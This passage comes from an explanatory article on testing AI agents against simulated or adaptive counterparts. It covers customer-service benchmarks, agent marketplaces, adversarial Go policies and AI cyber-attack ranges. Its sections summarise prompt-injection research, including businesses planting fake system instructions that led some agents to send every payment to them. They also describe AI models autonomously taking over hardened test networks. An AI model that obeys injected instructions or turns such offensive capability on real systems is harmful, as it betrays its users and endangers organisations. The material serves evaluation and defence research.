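3. The agent uses software tools to look up and change orders in a database.
4. When the customer ends the conversation, a program checks that the database matches the single correct outcome and that the agent gave the customer any figures she needed.

Yao and colleagues also measured consistency. If an agent passes a task in c of n attempts, they estimate the chance that k attempts would all succeed as

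pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from c. An agent that passes six of eight attempts has a pass^1 of 75% but a pass^4 of only 15/70, or 21%. In 2024, GPT-4o passed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt and about 25% on all of eight. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been about 2%, so GPT-4o must have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely.

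*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added technical support for mobile phones and gave the simulated customer tools. If the agent asks the customer to turn off airplane mode, the customer does so on a mock phone and reports what the screen shows. This keeps the customer's answers consistent with the state of the phone. Reviewers who read the conversations found errors by the simulated customer in 16% of the phone tasks, compared with 40% of the shop tasks and 47% of the airline tasks. Errors serious enough to make the task impossible occurred in 6%, 12% and 13% of conversations, respectively.

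In 2025, GPT-4.1 passed 34% of the phone tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 49%. By November 2026, the top two scores in Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, a ranking by an independent testing company, were both 99.1%, so the test can no longer distinguish between the best models. These scores also suggest that the simulated customers now make serious errors less often than the 6% that Barres and colleagues found, since an agent can't pass a task that such an error has made impossible.

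According to *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a leaderboard page, 24 of the 50 airline tasks had faults in their grading or instructions, so some old failures weren't the agents' fault either. Sierra's latest version of the benchmark, *τ³-Bench*, corrects many such faults and adds a simulated bank with 698 internal documents. GPT-5.2 passed about 25% of the banking tasks at launch. In December 2026 the top score in Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* was 51.3%. That ranking may not include the newest models, because Artificial Analysis had dropped the test from its main index in September, according to a notice reposted by the newsletter The Code.

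Much of the difficulty in the banking tasks lies in applying the bank's rules, so the lower scores don't show that the simulated customers became more realistic. Even when Sierra gave the agent exactly the right documents, its success rate rose only to about 40%. The new voice tests do make customers harder to deal with, because the simulated callers interrupt, have accents and call from noisy places. Three companies' voice agents passed 31% to 51% of tasks with clean audio and patient callers, but only 26% to 38% under these conditions.

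### The same agent with people

No one published a thorough comparison of *τ-bench*'s simulated customers with real people until the benchmark had been in use for more than a year. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) noted that direct comparisons of simulated and human users were still scarce. The design is still popular, and *T1-Bench* (2026) uses it across several service industries.

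In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each person received the instructions for four shop tasks and played the customer in a chat window. Zhou and colleagues used a similar method with Americans on all 165 original tasks.

| | Seshadri and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | About 340 in four countries | 451 in the United States |
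| Tasks | 18 (shop) | 165 (shop and airline) |
| Agent | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
| Success with people | 45.2% (US participants) | 63.6% |
| Success with simulated customers | 50% | Up to 77.8% |

The 50% follows from how Seshadri and colleagues chose their tasks. They ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picked three tasks at each level of success from none out of five to five out of five. The simulation therefore overestimated success with Americans by about five points on average, which may not sound like much. But the average conceals larger errors in both directions. To measure these, they calculated

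error = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|,

where hᵢ and sᵢ are the success rates with humans and simulated customers at difficulty level i, and wᵢ is that level's share of the human conversations. The result was 15.1 points. On the tasks that GPT-4o had never completed with a simulated customer, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On those it had completed three times out of five, it succeeded only 39% of the time.

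Chance probably explains part of the first gap. Tasks were classed as hardest because all five simulated runs failed, and the 0% in the comparison seems to come from those same runs. An agent that solves a task one time in five will still fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so a fresh set of simulated runs would probably have included some successes too.

The error also depends on who the customers are. GPT-4o succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English, almost exactly the simulated average, but 39.4% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. A company therefore can't correct a simulated score by subtracting a fixed number of points, because the score may be accurate for some of its customers and more than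 ten points too high for others.

Zhou and colleagues tested 31 language models as customers. The agent succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with real people. It succeeded less often with four models that developers had trained specially to imitate people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to those models' difficulty in following the instructions. By a measure of error like the one above, GPT-4o's results differed from people's by 9.6 points and GPT-5.1's by 17.2. Different groups of people differed from each other by 8.1 points, so GPT-4o predicted the agent's success almost as well as another group of people would have, even though its conversations looked quite unlike real people's.

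Neither study shows whether simulated customers change the ranking of agents, because people talked to only one agent in each. Zhou and colleagues repeated some of the simulations with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent but collected no new human conversations. If simulation adds the same number of points to every agent's score, the ranking stays the same. But suppose agent A completes 78% of tasks with simulated customers and 64% with people, while agent B, which asks clearer questions, completes 75% and 70%. A buyer who relied on the simulation would choose A, even though B completes more tasks with people.

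The results with people may themselves be too low. The participants were acting out someone else's request and could misread it, whereas a real customer knows what he wants. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and blamed the person alone for 62% of them. A paid participant also has less reason to persist than someone who wants his money back. But Zhou and colleagues discarded conversations in which people played their part badly, which may have raised their success rate. A study of customers with real problems could find a larger or smaller gap.

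### Why simulated customers are easier to serve

The most visible difference is that simulated customers are more polite than real people. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, 39% of simulated customers' messages included words such as "please" and "thank you", compared with 20% of people's. Politeness alone may not help the agent much, but simulated customers also volunteer more information. In Zhou and colleagues' data, 29% of people's messages were three words or shorter, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's.

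In one example, a customer wants to return an air purifier. The agent asked for his name and postcode, and for the order number if he had it. The person playing the customer typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273" and later answered another question with "I am not sure". The conversation took eight customer messages. When GPT-4o played the customer, it answered the same request in full sentences, wrote that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three messages.

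Simulated customers are also more patient than real people, so an agent that makes mistakes gets more help from them. In an airline task, when the agent looked up the wrong booking, the human customer just repeated "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologized for not knowing the booking number and told the agent to add bags to a different trip. Across all conversations, GPT-4o changed its approach or suggested an alternative in 19% of its messages, compared with 8% for people.

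A simulated customer can consult its instructions throughout the conversation, so it rarely forgets its request. Real customers forget order numbers, remember a second problem halfway through and sometimes don't know what they want. The studies can't measure how much this difference matters, because their human participants could also reread their instructions.

The simulated customer may also be the same model as the agent, or come from the same company. Two copies of a model might understand each other's phrasing unusually well, but there is little evidence that this raises scores. With GPT-4o as the agent, Seshadri and colleagues measured success rates of 67.8% when GPT-4o also played the customer, 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The highest score came with another company's model as the customer, perhaps because that model was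 more capable or had seen the tasks in training. Still, changing the customer moved the agent's score by up to about nine points.

Better instructions have not yet solved the problem. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for real people. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for real people, and the error in predicted success rose from 18 to 29 points. Seshadri and colleagues got somewhat better results by telling simulated customers to be less polite, which narrowed the gap for some of the groups that the simulations had represented worst.

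### Competing offers in a simulated market

Bargaining is harder to simulate than customer service, because each side gains from a price that is worse for the other. The simulated wholesalers in Vending-Bench bargain with one agent at a time. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, put agents on both sides of a market with up to 100 customers and 300 fictional restaurants and contractors. A customer's agent searched for suitable businesses, asked them questions, received offers and paid for one.

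The customer's gain from a purchase is

U = V × F − P,

where P is the price and V is twice the average price of what the customer wants. F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. If a meal costs $20 on average, an agent that finds a suitable one for $18 gains $22. If it pays $18 at a restaurant without the outdoor seating its customer asked for, it loses $18.

When Bansal and colleagues gave the agents the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible outcome. When the agents had to search for themselves, longer lists of results led to worse purchases. In the larger restaurant market, increasing the list from three results to 100 reduced customers' total gain by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

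One likely reason is that the agents rarely waited to compare offers. Every model favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. In its least biased result, GPT-4.1 chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time. If the competing offers were equally good, as the businesses were in a related test of search order, taking the first did the customer no harm. But the habit would hurt customers in a market where the fastest seller is not the best one.

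Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses manipulate their descriptions with fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about rivals or text disguised as a system instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4o and two small open models often sent every payment to the manipulative business when it used fake instructions. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may resist better.

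The businesses in these experiments didn't learn from their results, as Bansal and colleagues acknowledge. A real restaurant that noticed that the first offer usually won would reply instantly, perhaps before reading the request properly. One whose fake award didn't change Claude's choice could try something else the next day. The experiments therefore identify weaknesses that sellers could exploit but don't show how much customers would lose if they did.

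### Project Deal: real goods, with agents doing the haggling

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real goods and customers instead of invented ones. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees each received a budget of $100. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what price and in what negotiating style. Their agents then posted offers and haggled in the company's chat system, without consulting anyone. The agents had more than 500 items to trade and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. In one deal, an agent bought a man the same snowboard he already owned. The employees then met to exchange the goods.

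Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel and told participants only at the end which run was real. In two runs, including the real one, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. This random assignment makes it possible to measure the advantage of having a stronger negotiator.

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | p-value |
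|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Price when selling the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price when buying the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Chance of selling an item | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |

The average price was about $20, so the stronger model gained roughly 12% to 13% on each side of a deal. Two extra deals is also a large difference, since people averaged between five and six deals each. But Opus may have taken some of those deals from Haiku, in which case the advantage would shrink if everyone had Opus.

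The results also show that a negotiator's score depends on its opponent. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. Part of that gap may come from differences in what they sold, but the estimates in the table, which compare the same items, show the same pattern. An agent that looks skilful against a weak simulated buyer may do much worse against buyers with better agents.

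The people with weaker agents mostly didn't notice the difference. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 is fair to both sides, while those with Opus gave 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku one. This sample is too small to rule out a real preference, because even if 70% of people preferred the Opus result, a test on 28 of them would fail to detect it about half the time. Still, customer satisfaction looks like a poor way to evaluate a negotiating agent, because a customer who sees only one deal can't know what another agent would have got.

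In *Project Deal*, people supplied the goods and said what they wanted, but Claude did all the haggling on both sides, so the project doesn't test agents against human negotiators. The participants were also colleagues with no strong reason to exploit one another. A stranger selling a bicycle might study how Claude makes concessions, and a buyer might walk away.

### Is a poor simulation better than none?

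A test without a customer would miss many of an agent's failures. Barres and colleagues ran the phone tasks with the agent controlling everything, then with a simulated customer who had to carry out some of the steps. Adding the customer cut GPT-4.1's success rate by 18 points and o4-mini's by 25. Both models could often work out the repair but couldn't guide somebody else through it. Simulation is also cheap. One run through all of *τ²-Bench* cost about $40, so a developer can repeat it after every change to the agent, which would be impractical with hundreds of people.

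The argument against simulated customers is that they produce a score that looks precise but has an error of unknown size. Studies with real people have measured that error for two agents, and it varied with the model that played the customer, the difficulty of the task and the people's dialect. Those measurements don't show how large the error would be for a new agent or in another industry. Training agents with simulated customers may make this worse, because the agents could learn to rely on customers who explain everything in full sentences.

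Simulated customers are better for finding an agent's weaknesses than for showing that it will succeed with real people. A failure is useful evidence, because an agent that can't help a cooperative simulated customer will probably struggle with a terse or angry person. The developer should still read the conversation before changing the agent, since Seshadri and colleagues blamed the simulated customer alone for 40% of the failed simulations they examined. A high success rate is much weaker evidence. Zhou and colleagues argue that it shows only that the agent can handle that simulator, and they recommend checking a smaller set of tasks with people. Without such a check, a buyer has little reason to prefer an agent that scores 80% to one that scores 75%, because a different simulated customer could change either score by more than five points.

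Even a perfect imitation of the average customer would leave out people who try to exploit the agent. Simulated customers in *τ-bench* each have a fixed goal and one correct outcome, so none of them will try one argument after another to get free stock, as Wall Street Journal reporters did with Claude's shop.

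## Opponents who adapt: Go programs and defended networks

The board game Go, which computers play far better than people, provides more precise evidence than Claude's shop of what a persistent opponent can achieve. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that won 97% of its games against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, but lost to amateurs.

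### How strong KataGo was

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo learned by playing millions of games against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search explores how the game might continue. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. Without search, KataGo played like a weak professional. Wang and colleagues estimated that at 512 visits, its rating was more than 600 points above that of the world's top-ranked player. By the standard rating formula, that player would win at most about 3% of games against it.

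### Training an opponent for one program

The adversary trained only against a frozen copy of KataGo, which didn't learn from its defeats. The adversary started from a random network and learned from its own moves, not KataGo's. During its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

An untrained adversary would lose every game to the full KataGo and learn little, so Wang and colleagues first trained it against early, weak versions. Once it was winning more than half its games, they moved it to a stronger version. Later they also let KataGo search more.

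The adversary could submit any position to KataGo's network and get the output, but it couldn't read the network's weights. Anyone can get this much access by downloading KataGo. During games, the adversary could only place stones or pass.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to end the game early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and this adversary led KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and its training took 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version.

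They repeated the training against the protected version and got a different adversary. This one lures KataGo into building a ring of stones, surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo usually puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and its estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. The attack also works without the ban on early passing:

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
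|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo, but at 10 million visits a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

Training the ring adversary took about 2,223 GPU-days, or six years on a single V100 AI chip. This was about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computing, won 94% of its games at 4,096 visits.

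### People learn the trick

A Go expert on the research team studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. The expert won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based bot run by someone else, which was then the strongest bot available on the online server KGS. The expert also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since used the method against KataGo and four other leading programs.

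The adversary itself did much worse against programs it hadn't trained on, winning 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Its search still predicted KataGo's replies. A person who understands the attack can adjust to a new opponent, so an attacker may be able to find a weakness in a public program and use it against a private one.

As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before, although people had been playing KataGo since 2019. Those players could play the same program again and change their tactics, so even some informal adaptive testing had failed to reveal the weakness.

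### Average-case and worst-case strength

An agent's average-case strength is how well it does against a typical mix of opponents. Its worst-case strength is how well it does against the most damaging opponent it could face. Write w(π, o) for the chance that agent π beats opponent o. Then

average case = E[w(π, o)], with o drawn from P,

worst case = min w(π, o), over all o in B,

where P is a fixed mix of opponents and B contains every opponent that somebody could realistically produce.

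Suppose KataGo plays 1,000 opponents, including the adversary, and has a 99% chance of beating each of the others. Its expected win rate is 98.9%, so the adversary barely affects the average. But if the other side can choose who plays, it will send the adversary every time, and KataGo will win only about 3% of its games.

Ratings don't show this because they put every player on a single scale. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary, so no ranking of the three fits all the results.

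Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so nobody can calculate a program's worst-case win rate exactly. But a successful adversary sets an upper limit on it. KataGo won 2.7% of games against this adversary at 4,096 visits, so its worst-case win rate can't be higher at that setting. A failed attempt to train an adversary is much weaker evidence about the worst case, because a better attempt might succeed.

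A set of past attacks is another fixed mix P, not a worst-case test, even though every opponent in it is hostile. The same is true of the scripted market manipulation in *TraderBench*. Past attacks target earlier agents, and a developer who knows them can train a new agent to resist them. The new agent's average score against them is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform against an opponent who studies it.

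### Repairs to KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to address the ring attack by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the attack was under way. The original adversary won none of its 50 games against a May 2023 version limited to 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, using about half as much computing as before. It won 47% of 400 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, so the repair failed even with far more search.

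Playing more games against the old adversary would not have helped predict this. It had won none of 50 games, which already suggests its true win rate was below about 7%, and that estimate may well have been right.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested more thorough repairs. KataGo's developers had continued the special training, but a new adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits against the strongest version from the end of 2023. It used a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and the rule against repeating a position stops it from recapturing. The developers added examples of this and another new attack to the training in February 2024. A further adversary used a larger ring to beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games at 65,536 visits.

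Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo's developer had suggested that the blind spot might come from its convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. In a separate experiment, Tseng and colleagues replaced that network with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

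| Repair | Win rate of earlier adversaries | Win rate of a newly trained one |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training (May 2023) | 0% | 47% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Low single digits | 42% |
| Transformer network | 2.5% | 78% |

The transformer result makes the convolutional design an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never have to learn to judge a ring. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, a 2024 paper, tests a network that combines convolutional and transformer designs against the original ring adversary, but this doesn't show whether a new adversary would beat it. Tseng and colleagues cite evidence that such networks are more robust than convolutional ones of similar size but still vulnerable.

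The repairs did make attacks harder. Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary without using the intermediate versions from the nine rounds. It beat the final version in 81% of games at 512 visits, with less than 5% of the computing that went into that version. At 4,096 visits, it won only 4%. But the ninth-round adversary, which had more training, still won 42% at 65,536 visits.

Worst-case strength therefore depends partly on how much computing an attack takes. Tseng and colleagues ask how much is needed to train a winning adversary, and whether extra search can overcome that adversary. They also ask whether an agent makes losing blunders that a person would avoid. KataGo still does, since it loses to the ring, which a novice can easily learn to defend against. During the nine rounds, the attacking side used 18 times as much computing as the defending side, so repairing a known weakness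 took far less than finding the next one.

### How far the Go results apply elsewhere

Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be an easy setting in which to build a robust agent. KataGo is far better than any person, its opponent has a limited set of legal moves, and the game is adversarial by nature. An agent that reads arbitrary emails has none of these advantages.

Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, however, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Developers of strong programs for poker and the board game Stratego used other training methods, which might prevent such blind spots. The ring adversary also played about a million training games against a program that never changed. Someone attacking a shop's agent may not get that chance, because the shop can ban a customer after ten strange requests and update its agent overnight.

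These defences are weaker when many companies use the same model. An attacker could practise on one company's agent, or on a private copy if the model is public, and then use the same attack on another company that has never seen the attacker.

Language-model agents already face adaptive opponents through prompt injection, in which someone hides hostile instructions in content the agent reads, such as a web page. Developers generally designed and tested early defences against fixed sets of attacks, according to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the strongest fixed and adaptive attacks on several defences. With one small model, the attacks' average success rate rose from 21.7% to 41.8% when attackers could adapt, and with another it rose by 11.5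 points. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against two defences that change the agent's prompt. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites another study in which adaptive attacks got past all eight defences tested. The most robust defences in *AutoDojo* (2026) restrict where the details of an action may come from, for example by letting an agent pay only an account that the user named, instead of trying to recognize hostile text.

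Training against a changing attacker may also help. In *GPT-Red* (2026), attacking and defending models trained together, and the defenders improved fairly steadily on tests held out from training. KataGo made similar progress against known adversaries over its nine rounds, so the defenders in *GPT-Red* also need testing against an attacker that starts work after their training ends.

### When the agent is the attacker

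In cybersecurity tests, the agent is often the attacker, so it matters whether anyone fights back. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. They attempted a 32-step attack on a company network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Results kept improving as the models used more computing power, with no sign of a plateau. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had completed both ranges, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

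The company network in that test was small and weakly defended, and AISI had planted a way in. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted route. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had taken control of the target systems in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these figures:

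| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate of at least about 74%, with 95% confidence. The 11-out-of-11 result excludes runs that didn't finish.

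*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) notes that much of AISI's technical report consists of caveats. The range had automated protection on its computers, but no security operations centre, the team that watches a network for intruders. Neither people nor AI responded to incidents. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' protections, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. The network was small, had no real users and, unlike most companies' networks, didn't rely on cloud services.

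The missing defenders matter partly because the attacks took so long. Suppose a security team has a 5% chance each hour of noticing the intruder and removing it for good. An attack that always succeeds on the undefended range would then succeed about 45% of the time if it needs 15.4 hours, and about 11% of the time if it needs 42.6 hours.

### Attacks on networks that respond

RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that cyber tests include active defenders, and a few tests in 2026 have done so.

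*ZERO-APT* (2026) compared its own attacking system with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against a simulated defender at three levels of intensity. The defender detected 3.3% of attacks at the lowest level and 49.1% at the highest. Both attackers succeeded 94% of the time at the lowest level, but Claude Code trailed by 14 points at the middle level and 15 at the highest. Both used Claude Opus 4.7, so the gap comes from the software around the model. The paper links the gap to replanning, because an attacker that doesn't change its plan usually fails at the first setback against the strongest defender. If each attacker made 100 attempts per level, each gap is about two standard errors, which is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence of a difference.

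*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) is less conclusive. Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a network of 13 computers with and without an AI defender. Without a defender, it gained full control of six computers in about five hours in one run and 11 in about four hours in another. With a defender, it took over six in about 12 hours in one run and 11 in under five hours in another. The defender may have slowed one attack considerably, but the number of computers taken varied just as much without a defender.

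Irregular, a company that tests AI models' cyber abilities, measured some of the relevant skills separately. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it reports that the model averaged 100% on simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion, or avoiding detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. One model can therefore do much better than another on a range where nobody is watching, even if the two are about equally good at avoiding detection.

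### Overstating and understating the danger

A test without defenders can overstate the danger to a company with a good security team. An attacker that succeeds every time on Zero Energy might trigger an alarm in its second hour on a real network, and AISI's results can't show how often that would happen.

But many organizations don't have a good security team. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen more AI-assisted attacks on real organizations since September 2026. The attackers used weaknesses that were already well known. An undefended range may be fairly realistic for a small firm where nobody reads the alerts, and Zero Energy is probably harder to break into than that firm's own network.

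Tests can also understate the danger, because real attackers adapt too. AISI notes that larger budgets, better supporting software or a person guiding the model could all improve its results. Adding a simulated defender doesn't remove this problem if the defender always behaves the same way. As with the frozen KataGo, an attacker with enough time to practise may learn what the defender misses.

An attacker can also move on to another target after failing. Suppose defenders stop 90% of attacks and each attempt costs $168, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra. Someone who attacks 20 similar companies spends about $3,400 and has an 88% chance of getting into at least one, if the attempts are independent. The chance is lower if the companies warn each other, and higher if the attacker learns from each failure.

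## How to build evaluations that react

Evaluators have five main ways to make a test react, such as adding a defender to a cyber range. The more realistic ones generally cost more and are harder to repeat.

| Design | What it measures | What it misses | Cost | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay with fees | Known charges | All reactions | Very low | Near exact |
| Replay with an impact formula | Average cost of orders of a given size | Later changes in other people's behaviour | Very low | Near exact |
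| Interactive simulation | Chains of reactions, under stated assumptions | Reactions the designers left out | Low to moderate | High |
| Opponents trained against the agent | Weaknesses that a determined party could exploit | How often anyone would exploit them | Often high | Moderate, since retraining may find a different weakness |
| Live trials of growing size | Real reactions at the scale of the trial | Reactions at larger scales | High, and partly paid by other people | Low |

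Replays are useful for rejecting agents early. If a strategy loses money once the tester deducts ordinary fees, there is little point in giving it a real account. But a log only records how people responded to what somebody did. Petersson (2026) gives an example of the mistake this can cause in *Vending-Bench*, a talk about Andon Labs' real businesses. The company asked GPT-5.5, which was running its café in Stockholm, to justify the opening hours. The model concluded from past sales that the hours were ideal because the café had sold nothing outside them, but the café had never been open at any other time.

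An impact formula fills part of this gap. Finance has the square-root rule, which researchers have tested on millions of orders, but there is no equally well-tested formula for shops or hotels. Evaluations that use a formula also usually add the impact cost to the agent's own order but leave the later recorded prices unchanged.

An agent's result in an interactive simulation depends on the other participants. *Efficient Statistical Methods for Evaluating Trading Agent Performance* notes that researchers have to run many games, with several sets of opponents and different levels of supply and demand, before they can tell whether an agent has improved. A small simulation may also make agents look more alike than they are. In the market that Bansal and colleagues built, the gaps between models widened as the market became more complex.

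A trained opponent adapts, which makes it more realistic than a scripted one in some ways, but it may also be far more persistent than any real seller. Live trials avoid this problem, but they are expensive. Between March 4 and June 22, 2026, Claude models running Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco made 512 sales worth $17,194, and running the models cost $15,744. Petersson also reports that the shop's bank balance fell from about $100,000 to $66,612, partly because of rent. Three versions of Claude ran the shop during that time, so the trial doesn't measure how well any one of them would do.

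### One large order in two artificial markets

In *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019) used the same software to place large orders in a replayed market and in a simulated one.

For the replay, the researchers took an hour of recorded morning activity in one share, with 86,615 events, and resubmitted the orders to an artificial exchange at their original times. A test agent then bought twice the quantity on offer at the best price. They repeated this 100 times, starting each purchase five seconds later in the recording, and did the same for sales. The price jumped after each order and then drifted back towards its recorded path, fully after the sales but not quite after the purchases. The drift makes sense because the replay keeps submitting the recorded orders at their original prices, regardless of what the agent does.

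The simulated market had 100 simple traders. Each received noisy information about the share's value and chose at random whether to buy or sell. A fifth of the way through, the test agent bought or sold everything available within 1% of the best price. Balch and colleagues ran each trial twice with the same random numbers, once with the large order and once without it. This let them calculate

impact at time t = [P₁(t) − P₀(t)] / P₀(t),

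where P₁ is the price with the order and P₀ the price without it. Over 100 such pairs, the price settled at a new level instead of returning to the old one. One reason is that the traders who sold to the agent now held fewer shares and valued the next share more highly. Some traders also accepted the current price when it was close enough to what they wanted, so a change in price altered their next trades.

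The difference matters most for an agent that trades repeatedly. Suppose it buys in ten equal instalments, and each one permanently raises the price by 5 cents. The tenth instalment then costs 45 cents a share more than the first, and the average across all ten is 22.5 cents a share more than the first. A replay where the price recovers after each purchase leaves out this extra cost, so the agent may learn to trade far too much.

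The experiment doesn't establish how large the lasting effect is in a real market. The orders in the two tests differed in size, and the new price level follows from assumptions about how the simulated traders value shares. Balch and colleagues say the simulated result is closer to existing models of market impact, but they don't conclude that simulation is better overall.

### A shortfall account for a purchasing agent

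Implementation shortfall, which Perold defined for share portfolios, can also describe other agents. Suppose a purchasing agent saves its user $10 on each of 1,000 orders in a static test. In live use, sellers refuse 150 of the orders and raise the price of the other 850 by $3 each. Each completed order also costs $1 in fees.

| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Saving in the static test | 1,000 × $10 | $10,000 |
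| Refused orders | 150 × $10 | −$1,500 |
| Higher prices | 850 × $3 | −$2,550 |
| Fees | 850 × $1 | −$850 |
| Realised saving | 850 × $6 | $5,100 |

The shortfall is $4,900, or 49% of the saving on paper. A replay with fees would have predicted a saving of $9,000, which is still $3,900 too high. Refusals and higher prices account for 83% of the shortfall.

These amounts don't measure how much the user would gain by fixing each problem. The account lists refusals as a $1,500 loss, but if sellers stopped refusing orders and still raised their prices, the user would save $6 on each of the extra 150 orders, or $900 in total.

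The account also doesn't prove that the agent caused the price rises. If sellers would have raised prices by $1 anyway, only $2 of the $3 is a reaction to the agent. To find out how much of the rise the agent caused, the tester has to compare markets with and without it.

Repeating the account at several scales is also worthwhile. In the invented results below, the fee stays at $1, but sellers respond more strongly as the agent places more orders.

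| Orders attempted | Refused | Price rise | Saving per attempted order | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | $0.50 | $8.33 | $833 |
| 1,000 | 15% | $3.00 | $5.10 | $5,100 |
| 5,000 | 30% | $6.00 | $2.10 | $10,500 |
| 10,000 | 40% | $8.00 | $0.60 | $6,000 |

Placing 10,000 orders saves less in total than placing 5,000, much as a fund can grow past its most profitable size. A single score at 100 orders would not show this. The order count should include orders from other copies of the agent, because sellers respond to all of them.

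### Varying the costs and letting the agent respond

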